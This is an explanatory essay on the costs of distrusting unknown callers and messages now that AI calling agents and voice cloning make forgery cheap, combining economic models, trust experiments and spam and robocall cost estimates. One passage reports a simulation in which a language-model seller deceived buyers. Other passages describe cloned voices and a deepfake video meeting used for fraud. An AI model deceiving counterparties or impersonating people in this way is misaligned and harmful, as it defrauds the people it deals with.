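# The costs of blanket distrust when synthetic communication is cheap

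## What is blanket distrust, and why does cheap forgery encourage it?

Blanket distrust means treating every communication from an unknown source as false or hostile, without judging the individual case. People do this when they ignore every call from an unfamiliar number, delete every email from a stranger or assume that any damaging video is fake. The habit is old, but people have a new reason for it now that computers can produce convincing fake calls, messages, voices and pictures for cents. Some of the costs of blanket distrust fall on honest people who were trying to get in touch.

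Phone calls give the clearest example of blanket distrust. In *How does a local nephrologist work with a transplant team?*, rosemarya, a member of the Mayo Clinic's patient forum, told other patients about a husband who missed a video consultation because he had set his phone to silence calls from numbers it did not recognise. He had decided in advance to silence all unknown callers, so nobody judged whether this particular call was suspicious.

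Such a setting can have more serious consequences than a rebooked appointment. At 8:45 p.m. on 16 July 2024, Donald Caillier, a kidney patient, saw "Unknown Caller" on his ringing phone. In *Donald Caillier*, a thank-you letter on an organ-donation agency's site, he recalls wondering whether it was a scam or the call he had been hoping for since June 2019. He answered, and a transplant centre in Jackson, Mississippi, told him it had found him a kidney. Surgeons operated the next morning. The centre might have reached him some other way, but with the husband's setting, his phone would not have rung for that first call.

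Some hospitals and clinics hide their phone numbers to protect patients' privacy, so their calls look the same on a patient's screen as those from a swindler who hides a number to escape blame. University College London Hospitals (UCLH) never displays the number of the department that is calling, because some patients do not want family or friends to see it. According to UCLH's *Receiving phone calls from us*, a patient who rings back hears a recording saying that the caller will try again. In *A focus group study of enteric disease case investigation*, Canadian public-health investigators who trace the sources of gut infections described the same policy. Their health unit blocks its number in case the wrong person picks up a call from the sexual-health clinic. The blocked number also deters the right person from answering, and some investigators resorted to their personal phones.

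An unknown sender is a person or organisation that the receiver cannot recognise from a prior relationship. The husband's clinic counts as one because his phone could not identify it, even though the clinic knew him well. A receiver can make two errors about an unknown sender. False rejection is refusing or disbelieving an honest communication, and false acceptance is answering or believing a deceptive or unwanted one. Silencing all unknown callers prevents false acceptance of their calls, but it also rejects every honest caller among them. Selective trust instead means accepting some unknown senders and refusing others, based on evidence that separates the honest from the dishonest.

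Two pieces of hospital advice show selective trust in practice. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *How to Prevent Missed Calls on Your Smartphone* tells cancer patients to turn off the setting that silences unknown callers. MyMichigan Health, an American health system whose name scammers had been using, told patients in The Alpena News' *MyMichigan warns community of phone scam impersonating health system* (2026) to hang up on any unexpected request for private information and call back on a verified number. A patient can follow both instructions, though they seem opposed, by answering unknown calls, giving nothing away, and checking through a route the caller does not control.

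That policy takes time on every call. *Medicare scam calls flood Wisconsin* (Albers and Karr, 2026) describes a man who gets up to 15 calls a day from swindlers using the name of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Simple rules of thumb do not always help. *Bellingham police warn of ‘shocking’ hospital scam call* (KIRO 7, 2026) reports that in July 2026 police in Bellingham, Washington, warned of hospital impostors who told people that a loved one might die. The callers had not so far asked for money, so someone who had learned to hang up at the first mention of payment would have stayed on the line.

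### How messages lost their price

Strangers' messages once carried some evidence of good faith because they took effort. The computer scientist Emilio Ferrara argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) that courts, banks and newsrooms built their routines for a world in which certain proofs were "costly to fabricate and therefore informative". Economists call such a proof a costly signal, an act that shows quality or sincerity because it is harder for those who lack them. This difference in difficulty matters more than the expense itself. A stamp costs an honest writer and a swindler the same, but the honest writer needs one letter, while the swindler needs thousands because most people will ignore them.

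Email eliminated the cost of postage. In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the Digital Equipment Corporation, sent an advertisement to about 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. An American first-class stamp then cost 13 cents, so posting the advertisement would have cost about $52, and posting a million letters would have cost $130,000. At that rate, a swindler who takes $500 from each victim would have to deceive about one recipient in 3,850 to cover the postage. If he can email a million people for less than $500, he can profit from a single victim.

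Telephone calls also became cheap, but more slowly. When AT&T opened its coast-to-coast line in 1915, a three-minute call between New York and San Francisco cost $20.70. In October 2026, Twilio, which lets software place calls, charged 1.4 cents a minute within the United States, or just over four cents for three minutes, and rented a local number for $1.15 a month (Twilio, 2026). With cheap calls alone, a swindler still had to either pay someone to talk or play a recording. A recording cannot answer questions, so any caller who could hold a conversation was at least using a person's time.

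AI calling agents, programs that listen and reply aloud, took that away. Retell AI, a firm that sells them, listed prices of 7 to 31 cents a minute on its price page, *Full Transparency*, in April 2026, and as little as 3 cents for its largest customers. The page still listed language models from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates probably go back to 2025. Dialling a number from a batch cost half a cent. A human caller on the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour costs about 12 cents a minute, whether or not anyone picks up. If an unanswered call takes half a minute, it costs the human caller's employer 6 cents and the agent's owner about half a cent. When people refuse to answer strangers, each unanswered call therefore costs a clinic that rings its patients by hand about twelve times as much as it costs a swindler using an agent, and more than that if a nurse is dialling.

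Chinese prices are lower still. Huxiu's *群众为啥不接陌生电话，三大运营商别装糊涂* (2026), an opinion piece on why people no longer answer unknown numbers, put a single agent's output at more than 1,000 calls a day, at prices starting a little over 0.1 yuan (under three American cents) a minute. Its writer counted 76 calls in a month on his own phone, 13 from couriers and food deliverers and the rest from marketers or swindlers. This is only one person's experience, but it illustrates the base rate, the share of communications from unknown senders that are honest and wanted, which was about 17 per cent in his case. The same piece cites survey data, relayed by Shanghai's consumer council, in which Chinese users missed 68 per cent of unknown calls on an average day in 2025. "Missed" includes calls that people never noticed as well as calls they refused, so the figure is an upper limit on deliberate distrust.

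### Voices, faces and tailored text

A recognisable voice used to be good evidence of who was speaking. In November 2026 ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company, sold artificial speech at 4 to 8 cents a minute. Its customers can copy a person's voice from as little as ten seconds of recording, though ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* recommends one or two minutes. In 2025 this feature came with a $5-a-month plan; according to ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, it comes with a free account. Users must confirm that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice, and the company says it can trace any audio back to the account that made it. But only the slower, more faithful version makes customers prove that the voice is their own, as Limebear explains on the company's behalf in *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*.

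Safeguards of this kind bind only a company's own customers. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, January 2026) presents a system that clones a voice from three seconds of speech and can begin talking within a tenth of a second, fast enough for a live call. The team released the models under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them free of charge, so the only remaining expense is the computer. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another cloning system, lists impersonation and attempts to fool voice-based identity checks among the possible misuses.

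Cloning a voice helps a swindler only when the victim knows that voice. Patients do not know the voice of the hospital's scheduler, so a swindler posing as the scheduler gains nothing from a clone. Voice cloning therefore threatens trust between relatives and colleagues, and refusing strangers gives no protection against it. Ferrara recounts a fraud that Hong Kong police described in early 2024, in which an employee joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers. The criminals had assembled the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings.

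Generating video from scratch still costs more than generating speech. In September 2025 Google cut the price of Veo 3, a model that generates video with sound, from 75 to 40 cents a second. That is still $24 a minute, about 300 times ElevenLabs' higher rate for speech. The technical obstacles are shrinking faster than the price. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes how adding one small component and doing a fairly short round of further training lets a video generator produce speech in a voice taken from a short recording. On 674 test items from 30 speakers, automatic voice-comparison systems rated the result closer to the real speaker than the output of five dedicated speech-cloning systems.

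The cost of forgery fell most for writing. A letter that mentioned the reader's job, town or recent purchase used to imply that somebody had looked these things up. Retell AI listed chat messages from a fifth of a cent each, so a thousand individual replies could cost as little as $2. Ferrara stresses how well such messages fit their context more than how realistic they are, because a fraud that copies an organisation's style and working habits lacks the oddities that would otherwise have put the reader on guard.

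Deception is not new, as Ferrara concedes, and the same prices help honest senders too. A clinic that can remind each patient for a few cents will reach more of them. But sending many honest messages also adds to distrust. EMARKETER's *Spam concerns are making it harder for providers to reach patients* argues that people have learned to treat unknown numbers as spam because health systems themselves make so many calls.

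### Four questions in one

"Can I trust this?" runs together four questions, and evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on the others.

Authentication is proof that a communication comes from the source it names. Callers can fake the number that appears on a phone's screen, so MyMichigan Health warned its patients not to rely on it as authentication.

A message's source doesn't determine whether its content is true. A real laboratory can call a patient with someone else's result, and an anonymous tip can be completely accurate.

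The receiver also has to judge whether the sender means well, and inspecting the message can't fully reveal that. An insurance salesman may give his real name and accurate prices and still be a nuisance, and a blackmailer may threaten to publish something true.

The last question is whether a machine made the message. People worry about this a lot, but it may be the least useful of the four. Retell AI invites businesses to treat its agents as an outsourced call centre, and a clinic that does so will make automated calls that are authentic, accurate and welcome. A person with a script can tell the Bellingham lie as well as a program can, so a perfect detector of synthetic speech would block the clinic's calls and let the human liar's through.

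Knowing who sent a message provides some evidence about its honesty, because an identifiable sender has a reputation to lose and can receive complaints. Blanket distrust reverses this inference, treating the lack of an identifiable sender as proof that the content is false and the purpose bad.

### The costs, and the losses that distrust prevents

The most direct harm from blanket distrust is lost contact, such as the missed consultation, or the kidney offer if it had gone unheard. Checking also takes time. Someone who hangs up and finds the hospital's proper number spends several minutes on it, and the honest caller spends time calling again and proving their identity. The time, money and failed attempts that checks impose on honest people are called verification friction.

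Third, blanket distrust harms newcomers. An established firm or a well-connected applicant can get by on existing relationships, but new businesses and first-time applicants are unknown to almost everyone they approach. Economists would call the newcomers' loss an externality, because the receiver who refuses them does not bear it.

Doubt can also help the guilty, because once people expect fakes, a person caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. Ferrara describes two ways for a society to fail: it can believe convincing fabrications, or it can become so cynical that it rejects true evidence along with false. The liar's dividend is part of the second failure. Finally, organisations spend money on filters, verification software and staff to run them. Ferrara uses the phrase "epistemic tax" for both this spending and the friction of everyday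 checks.

Distrust also prevents losses, which for fraud alone may be large. The Wisconsin man who ignores 15 calls a day is protecting his savings and his time. But the number of refused calls is a poor measure of this benefit, because most people who answered a swindler would have hung up having lost only a minute. The number can also overstate the harm, because some genuine callers can leave a message. Memorial Sloan Kettering notes that an iPhone sends silenced callers to voicemail, so if a clinic leaves a message and the patient plays it the same day, the false rejection may cause only a short delay.

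## When does it pay to ignore every unknown sender?

Ignoring every unknown sender makes sense when honest contacts are so rare, or worth so little, that their value doesn't make up for the harm and effort of dealing with the bad ones. That threshold depends on four quantities: p, the share of unknown contacts that are honest and wanted; V, the value of an honest contact to the receiver; L, the average loss from a bad one; and c, the attention that any contact takes.

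### The receiver's break-even point

Suppose someone answers a call from an unknown number. With probability p the caller is honest and the call brings V. With probability 1 − p the caller is a swindler or a nuisance and the call costs L. Either way the receiver spends c. The expected gain from answering is

pV − (1 − p)L − c.

Refusing brings nothing and costs nothing, so answering pays only if this sum is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(V + L) > L + c, or

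p > (L + c) / (V + L).

For example, a receiver might get 10 honest calls and 40 bad ones in a month. An honest call is worth $5, and attention costs 10 cents a call. The average loss from a bad call is 50 cents, which is what a swindler inflicts by taking $500 from one listener in a thousand. The threshold share of honest calls is then 0.60/5.50, or 10.9 per cent. Here the share is 20 per cent, so the receiver should answer. The honest calls bring $50, the bad ones take $20 and attention costs $5, which leaves $25.

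Then calling gets cheaper and the 40 bad calls become 120. The number of honest calls stays the same, but they now make up 7.7 per cent of the total, and answering everyone loses $23. A sensible receiver who can't tell the calls apart refuses them all, and recorded fraud falls to zero. A bank or phone company that counted only fraud would call this a success, and nobody would record the loss of $50 in honest contact.

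Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, describe the same choice for a buyer reading a seller's claim about a second-hand phone. They define the buyer's tolerance as the gain from accepting a good phone divided by the loss from accepting a bad one. In the example above, an honest call brings $4.90 after subtracting the cost of attention and a bad one costs 60 cents, so the tolerance is about 8.2. If there are ten honest calls, the receiver does better to answer every call when there are up to 81 bad ones, and to refuse them all when there are 82 or more.

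For the phone buyer, a dud typically costs far more than a missed bargain. If the loss from a dud (L) is $50 and the gain from a good deal (V) is still $5, accepting is worthwhile only when more than about 91 per cent of sellers are honest. So it can be reasonable to answer a stranger's call when the chance of honesty is one in nine, but refuse to send that stranger money when it is nine in ten.

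The same reasoning supports answering, giving nothing away and calling back on a verified number. Suppose this policy cuts the average loss from a bad call to 5 cents but triples the attention cost to 30 cents per call. With 120 bad calls, answering brings $50, less $6 in losses and $39 in attention. The remaining $5 is a poor return for a month of interruptions, but it is better than the return from refusing everyone or answering carelessly.

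V is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. It should measure only what the receiver gains by answering now instead of hearing from the caller later. If most honest callers leave a voicemail and the receiver plays it the same day, V might be 50 cents. The threshold then rises to 60 per cent, and silencing strangers is usually right. But V is an average, and a rare important call can raise it a lot. If one honest call in 1,000 is worth $50,000, as a kidney offer might easily be to Donald Caillier, the average rises from $5 to about $55 and the threshold drops to 1.1 per cent. He would do well to answer even if 900 bad calls came with every ten honest ones. Silencing strangers can therefore be reckless for him but sensible for someone else who receives the same mix of calls.

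### What the refused sender loses

The calculation so far counts only the receiver's gains. Suppose each honest caller also gains $5 from being heard, because the clinic fills an appointment or the tradesman gets a job.

| If the receiver answers everyone | 40 bad calls | 120 bad calls |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's gain from 10 honest calls | $50 | $50 |
| Receiver's losses from bad calls | −$20 | −$60 |
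| Receiver's attention | −$5 | −$13 |
| **Receiver's result** | **$25** | **−$23** |
| Honest callers' gain | $50 | $50 |
| **Receiver and honest callers together** | **$75** | **$27** |

With 120 bad calls, refusing to answer saves the receiver $23 but imposes an externality on honest callers, a $50 loss, so the two sides together are $27 worse off. In this example, refusing is best for the receiver but not for the two sides together when there are between 82 and 164 bad calls. With fewer, the receiver does better by answering, and with more, refusing is best even when the honest callers' gains count in full.

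Economists had worked out versions of this argument for junk mail and telemarketing well before AI calling agents were on sale. In Anderson and de Palma's model (*Information congestion*, 2009), receivers give attention according to the average benefit of the messages they get. A do-not-call list, which lets each person opt out, does better in this model than banning the calls, but too many people opt out. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, 2006) judge a message by its total benefit to sender and recipient, minus the costs of sending and reading it. By that standard, some unwelcome calls should get through. If a call earns an honest salesman three dollars and the annoyance to the receiver amounts to one dollar, the call is worth making, but a filter that protects the receiver will block it. Few people would accept that this obliges them to take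 the call, and the argument is more persuasive if the salesman has to compensate them.

Fraud losses also complicate the sum because the swindler gains some of what the victim loses. When a swindler takes $500 from a pensioner, the pensioner is $500 poorer and the swindler $500 richer. Economists call this a transfer. Suppose that half of the $60 in losses is transfers and the other half is distress, wasted hours and other damage that benefits nobody. Someone who gives the swindler's gain full weight would subtract only $30, so answering everyone would be worth $57 instead of $27. Even without the honest callers' gains, the total would be $7, so refusal would still look wasteful.

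Most people would rightly object to counting a thief's takings as a benefit. There is also an economic objection, because swindlers spend money and working time on fraud. If fraud is profitable, more swindlers will take it up until they spend nearly as much as they steal, and society then loses those resources instead of the stolen money. Under either objection, most or all of the $60 should be counted as a loss again. The receiver's own decision doesn't change, since the receiver loses the money wherever it goes.

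### How refusal changes who calls

The example assumed a fixed set of callers, but callers respond to being ignored. Each unanswered call costs about 6 cents for a clinic that dials by hand and half a cent for the owner of an AI agent. Ignoring the cost of conversation, an honest caller who dials by hand and gains $5 from each answered call will keep calling until only about one call in 80 is answered. One who gains 50 cents will give up once fewer than one in eight people answer. A swindler who uses an AI agent and makes an average of 50 cents from each answered call can continue until the rate falls to one in 100. So if nine in ten people stop answering strangers, honest callers with little to gain will give up while swindlers keep calling.

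When honest callers give up, receivers who were still answering can stop too. In the earlier example of a month with 10 honest calls and 40 bad ones, answering brought in $25. If five of the honest callers give up, answering brings in 50 cents. If a sixth gives up, it loses $4.40, and this receiver also starts refusing everyone, even though the number of bad calls hasn't changed. Economists call it unravelling when each withdrawal gives somebody else a reason to withdraw.

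Honest callers may try again, as UCLH promises to do in its recording. If all 130 callers dial three times, the phone rings 390 times in the month. At 2 cents of annoyance a ring, that costs someone who answers none of them $7.80, so refusal is no longer free unless the phone is silent. A second attempt is not a reliable sign of good faith, because redialling is cheaper for the agent's owner than for the clinic. Van Zandt (2004) describes the general problem in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, where receivers' attention becomes the bottleneck as sending becomes cheap. Making messages costlier shifts the sorting to senders, who already know what their messages contain.

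The best-known account of unravelling is about used cars. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagines sellers who know how good their cars are and buyers who know only the average. In a dollar version of his example, owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from nothing to $2,000, and a buyer values each car at 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars below $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car left is worth only $562.50 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold, although each would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner, by $500 on average.

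Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives away as well as the money buyers lose. He also observes that when buyers judge by an average, a seller's good quality mostly improves the reputation of the whole group. Both points apply to unknown callers. A clinic that calls its patients only when necessary makes people slightly more willing to answer every unknown number, but gets almost none of the benefit itself. A health system that calls too often likewise makes people less willing to answer any unknown number.

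Unknown calls differ from Akerlof's car market because callers don't sell at a price. His market collapses because a single falling price drives out the best cars first. Callers face a falling chance of an answer, and those with the most to gain keep trying longest. A transplant centre will ring again after a survey researcher or a new shop has given up. The honest calls that remain are therefore worth more on average, which raises V and gives receivers some reason to keep answering, an effect that has no counterpart in Akerlof's example.

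A dishonest owner in a used-car market has one bad car to sell, while a swindler with an AI agent can place thousands of calls. The share of calls that are honest can therefore fall sharply even if people are as honest as before. If one person in 1,000 is a swindler and dials 1,000 times as often as each other person, about half of all strangers' calls are dishonest.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies Akerlof's argument to networks of AI agents that advertise their own skills to customers. Any agent can claim anything for free and nobody checks, so good and bad agents make the same claims. Customers learn nothing from these claims and place the same low trust in every agent. Screening can separate good agents from bad ones, but only if keeping up a false claim costs more than it earns. Anyone can likewise say "This is your hospital calling" for free, so a receiver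 has to fall back on the base rate. Proof of origin would help if swindlers found it hard to obtain.

*Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market in which language models played 12 sellers and 12 buyers over 50 rounds. A single deceiver controlled up to nine of the sellers and passed off poor cars as better ones. Buyers made roughly ten bids a round when three sellers were deceptive and about six when nine were. Bidding thus fell by about 40 per cent, while the number of honest sellers fell by two thirds, from nine to three. The market shrank but did not disappear, and the deceiver's share of revenue rose from under 5 per cent to between 10 and 17 per cent. Buyers could see each seller's reputation score, which stayed nearly perfect for honest sellers and fell to 0.4 or 0.5 for deceptive ones, but they did not use the scores systematically. Adding a "Skeptical Guardian" to the buyers'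 software improved their overall result from a heavy loss to nearly breaking even. These buyers had been too trusting, and they had the information to judge sellers individually. The experimenters ran each setting only three times, and software that has to keep shopping may not behave like a person deciding whether to answer an unknown caller.

### Why a refuser may never find out

Suppose the police close a large fraud operation and the 120 bad calls fall back to 40, so answering is worth $25 a month again. Someone who refuses every stranger can't directly discover this. Their list of missed calls gets shorter, but it doesn't show whether the swindlers or the clinics have stopped calling. A voicemail from an honest caller reveals the mistake, but honest callers who hang up without leaving a message look the same as swindlers.

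In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) tested this trap with money. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game. They could keep a sum or hand it to the stranger, which quadrupled it, and the stranger then either split the total or kept everything. According to Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, 120 people watched 56 videos, with €7.50 at stake each time. A stranger who shared would return €15, so participants stood to gain €7.50 from justified trust and lose €7.50 from misplaced trust. With no attention cost, the formula puts the threshold at 50 per cent.

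Participants thought that 52 per cent of the people in the videos would share, which made trusting them barely worthwhile. In fact 80 per cent did, so handing over the money would have earned €4.50 on average. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes three feedback conditions: some participants never found out what a person had done, some found out only if they had trusted that person, and some always found out. Only the group that always found out corrected its pessimism. Participants who got feedback only after trusting someone learned about betrayals, but never learned that some of the people they had turned down would have shared.

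Accounts differ on how completely feedback corrected the bias. Fetchenhauer and colleagues write that the bias vanished with full feedback, but the abstract of the original paper reports only that cynicism was lower. Dean gives the final estimate as 71 per cent, nine points below the true figure. By Dean's figures, the gap closed by about two thirds, and participants with full feedback handed over the money 70 per cent of the time.

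Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* reports another suggested explanation for the pessimism, that people underestimate others because it is "better safe than sorry" when misplaced trust can lead to a large loss. Both explanations can be true, since this one concerns why people might have evolved to be wary and the other concerns why experience doesn't correct them. But this caution can count the same danger twice. A large loss, L, already raises the threshold in the formula, so someone who also lowers their estimate of p because the loss is large will refuse offers worth accepting even after accounting for the danger.

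Low expectations don't always lead to refusal, however. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two studies in which players could hand over $5 in the hope of getting $10 back. On average, players put the chance of repayment at 45 per cent in one study and 59 per cent in the other, but 79 and 90 per cent of partners actually repaid. Given those beliefs and the odds players demanded for an ordinary gamble, only 30 per cent should have trusted their partner, yet 64 and 56 per cent did. Dunning and colleagues attribute this to a social norm against insulting strangers by implying that they are dishonest.

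That norm may be weaker when a phone silences callers automatically and nobody has to turn anyone down. But Dunning and colleagues also found that people trusted just as often when their decision was private, so the norm may not depend on being observed. A larger problem with applying these results to phones is that most strangers in the games were honest, whereas a few swindlers with dialling software can make more calls than all other unknown callers combined. A person who expects the worst of an unknown caller may therefore be correct. The experiments show how a mistaken belief survives, but not whether people's beliefs about callers are mistaken.

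Refusing everyone prevents a receiver from learning which strangers are honest, but answering everyone can also mislead him. Arcaklioglu and Eksin study a seller whose public score drops only when somebody detects a lie, so undetected lies don't affect it. Suppose he lies about half of his bad phones and buyers catch one lie in five. Under the paper's updating rule, his score for honesty settles at about 83 per cent, when the true figure is 50. A receiver who answers everyone and never notices the small deceptions would likewise think too well of strangers.

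A receiver who ignores every unknown caller could answer a few calls to test whether conditions have improved. In the bad month with 130 calls, answering every tenth one would cost about $2.30 on average, far less than the $25 a month the receiver could recover if conditions had improved. But those 13 calls would include only about one honest caller, so it might take several months to notice a change, and one large fraud in that time would cost far more than the average. A phone company or a hospital can learn much faster by pooling the experience of thousands of people.

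### Trusting too little and trusting too much

If trusting too much and trusting too little are both costly, people who trust a moderate amount should do best. In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2016) compared individuals' incomes with how strongly they believed that others can be trusted. Income rose with trust up to a point and then fell. They suggest that the most trusting people take too many social risks and get cheated more often, while the most suspicious avoid being cheated but pass up profitable opportunities. People whose beliefs were close to the actual trustworthiness of the population did best. They compare the income lost by trusting too much or too little to the income lost by not going to college.

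The threshold formula shows why a hump should appear. Suppose that 75 per cent of people are trustworthy, and that opportunities have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, with equal sums at stake. Someone who knows the true figure accepts every opportunity with a threshold below 75. A pessimist who believes the figure is 45 per cent also turns down those between 45 and 75, which would have made money on average, and loses 16 per cent of the possible gain. An optimist who trusts everybody also accepts those between 75 and 100, which lose money on average, and ends up 11 per cent short. Losses grow with the square of the error, so an error twice as large loses four times as much.

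Income and trust can also be related for other reasons. For example, people with money can afford to be cheated now and then, and may become more trusting as a result. Studies that follow the same people over time partly address this problem. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite work by Stavrova and Ehlebracht in the United States and Germany, in which trust predicted income up to nine years later, after allowing for earlier income, education and health. They also cite a 2025 study by Brandt and colleagues that found no significant effect. Trusting people can earn more on average even if income peaks at a moderate level of trust. If most people underestimate others, as Fetchenhauer and colleagues report from their trust games, then most people are below that peak and would gain from trusting somewhat more.

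All this evidence concerns trust in people generally. Someone can think well of most people and still silence unknown callers, knowing that a few swindlers place most of the calls. The income data do support the idea that avoiding every deception can be expensive. Fetchenhauer and colleagues conclude from their review that trust works best as a conditional strategy, in which a person starts out trusting and watches for signs of dishonesty. With phone calls, how well this works depends on what signs the person can detect before the call does harm.

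## What do the estimates of spam, robocall and fraud losses measure?

The break-even formula requires values for L, the average loss from a bad contact, and V, the value of an honest one. Economists, regulators and police have published many estimates relevant to L, but hardly any relevant to V. The estimates of L also measure different things. Some measure the monetary value of the time people spend dealing with spam, and others measure the money victims say they lost. The best-known American figure for robocalls includes both.

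### Five seconds per spam message

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012), the usual starting point for email, estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British campaign against unsolicited advertising, reconstructed the calculation. Spammers sent about 90 billion messages a day, and filters caught all but 1.2 per cent, which left 1.08 billion a day in people's inboxes, or 394 billion a year. At five seconds each, people spent 547.5 million hours deleting them, worth $13.7 billion at $25 an hour. Anti-spam software, servers and staff added $6.5 billion, for a total of about $20.2 billion.

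The result depends on both the volume of spam and the share that gets past the filters. If spammers sent only 50 billion messages a day but between 1.8 and 3.0 per cent got through, the same arithmetic would put the cost of people's time at $11.4 to $19 billion.

The estimate of five seconds per message matters more, because each second adds $2.7 billion a year to the total. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), asked some people he knew and came up with one second, which cuts the cost of users' time to about $2.8 billion by his rounding. Nucleus Research's *Spam the repeat offender* (2007) gives 16 seconds for office workers, which would raise it to $43.8 billion. Someone who deletes a message from its subject line may well take one second, and someone who opens it may take 16. Earlier estimates also varied widely, and the Pew Research Center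 (2003) found figures between $10 billion and $87 billion a year for American business alone.

Stop Junk Mail also objected to the wage. If Americans received all this spam, the average American internet user would get 4.4 messages a day and lose 22 seconds, worth 15 cents at that wage. Nobody would otherwise have earned 15 cents in those seconds, which is a good reason not to describe the $13.7 billion as lost output. But people also value their free time, so the right price isn't zero.

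Its other objection is harder to answer. The 90 billion messages went to the whole world, but Rao and Reiley's abstract assigns the cost to Americans. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes a sentence from the published article that describes the same $20 billion as the cost "worldwide". For a worldwide estimate, $25 an hour is far too high for most of the people deleting the spam, while an estimate for Americans alone should count fewer messages. If Americans received a quarter of the spam, for example, their lost time would be worth about $3.4 billion.

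### A hundred dollars of harm for every dollar earned

Rao and Reiley compare their $20 billion estimate of spam's cost with the income of spammers and the merchants who advertise through them, which they put at about $200 million a year worldwide. Spam therefore cost other people about $100 for every dollar it brought in. They call this the externality ratio and use it to compare spam with other activities that harm bystanders.

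The ratio varies with the source and the figures used. Reiley and Rao (2012), an earlier version of the paper, described it as $100 of harm per dollar of profit, not revenue, and said it was three times the ratio for car theft, which would put car theft at about 33 to one. Hern's account of the published article says car theft costs society around $10 billion and earns thieves around $1 billion, a ratio of ten to one. Hern and Gans both give spammers' revenue as $300 million, which lowers the ratio for spam to about 67 to one. Using Gans's figure of one second per message as well lowers it to about 31 to one.

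Even a ratio of 31 is far worse than that of driving a car, which, in Hern's summary, imposes about 5 cents of harm a mile and brings about 60 cents of benefit. So the claim that spam is exceptionally wasteful holds under any of these assumptions, but the comparison with car theft depends on which ones a reader accepts.

These estimates are of little help in measuring the cost of distrust. In a passage that Hern quotes, Rao and Reiley list "missing an important message that went to the junk mail folder" among the harms of spam. But their $20 billion estimate covers only deletion time and anti-spam spending. It leaves out the cost of honest messages that are lost because a filter discards them or because the sender's server is on a blocklist.

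Estimates of this kind therefore make aggressive filters look better than they are. Nucleus Research reported that the annual cost of spam per office worker fell from $1,934 in 2004 to $712 in 2007, and that many companies were flagging messages more aggressively. Workers probably did save time, but the method counts only time spent on spam that reaches the inbox. It would show the same saving even if the filters were also discarding legitimate mail.

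Rao and Reiley estimated that without filters people would receive about 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion, though they doubted that email would stay popular if that happened. Gans replied that this cost could never arise because people would stop using email. He suggested treating the $8 billion to $20 billion as the price of keeping email open to strangers, and wondered whether it was worth paying when people could instead accept messages only from known contacts. Answering that question requires an estimate of what honest strangers' messages are worth.

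### From ten cents a call to $13.5 billion

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made the corresponding estimate for telephone calls in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2020), an order that required phone companies to authenticate callers' numbers. In estimating the benefits of eliminating illegal robocalls (automated calls), it multiplied 30 billion scam robocalls a year by ten cents each to get $3 billion for nuisance and wasted time.

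Ten cents for every call is probably not a conservative figure, although the FCC's order calls it one. At Rao and Reiley's $25 an hour, ten cents is the value of about 14 seconds. That seems reasonable for a call that someone answers or gets up to look at, but too much for a call that a phone silences. The order also cites a Consumer Reports finding that 70 per cent of Americans don't answer calls from unrecognised numbers, although some of them still hear the phone ring and are interrupted by it.

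The number of calls is also doubtful. According to the order, the 30 billion scam calls made up 47 per cent of all robocalls, which implies a total of about 64 billion. Consumer Action's *FCC votes to allow phone carriers to block robocalls* gives 47 billion for 2018, and YouMail, a company that makes a robocall-blocking app, counted over 58 billion in 2019. If 47 per cent of those calls were scams, the nuisance cost would be $2.2 billion using the 2018 total or $2.7 billion using the 2019 one. The FCC may instead have reached 30 billion by rounding up a separate estimate of 29.3 billion illegal robocalls a year, given in Perkins Coie's *FCC Continues Uphill Battle Against Unwanted Robocalls*.

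Smithville, a small phone company, objected that $3 billion came to only 55 cents per phone line per month and asked whether that justified the rule. The FCC answered that the sum was consistent with five or six scam calls per line per month, and that it had to show only that benefits exceeded costs.

Most of the larger total comes from a survey by Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app. In April 2019 Truecaller reported that 17 per cent of respondents had lost money to a scam in the previous 12 months. It multiplied this share by 253 million American adults to get 43 million victims, then by an average loss of $244 to get $10.5 billion. Each percentage point adds $617 million to the estimate, so if two in every hundred respondents mistakenly counted a scam from before the 12-month period, the estimate would be $1.2 billion too high.

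The FCC attributed the whole $10.5 billion to "fraudulent robocall schemes", but Truecaller was counting victims of phone scams in general. Its figure would have included losses to scammers who dialled by hand, which no robocall rule would have prevented. Adding the $3 billion for nuisance gives $13.5 billion, which combines lost time with stolen money. An economist might count part of the stolen money as a transfer.

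The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), a proposal to extend authentication to older networks, misdates the $13.5 billion total, describing it as a loss to the economy "in 2020 alone". The figure comes from the earlier order, which the commission adopted on 31 March 2020, when Truecaller's survey was already almost a year old. The 2025 document also puts victims' losses from robocall scams at up to $850 million a year, about a twelfth of Truecaller's figure, and doesn't explain the difference.

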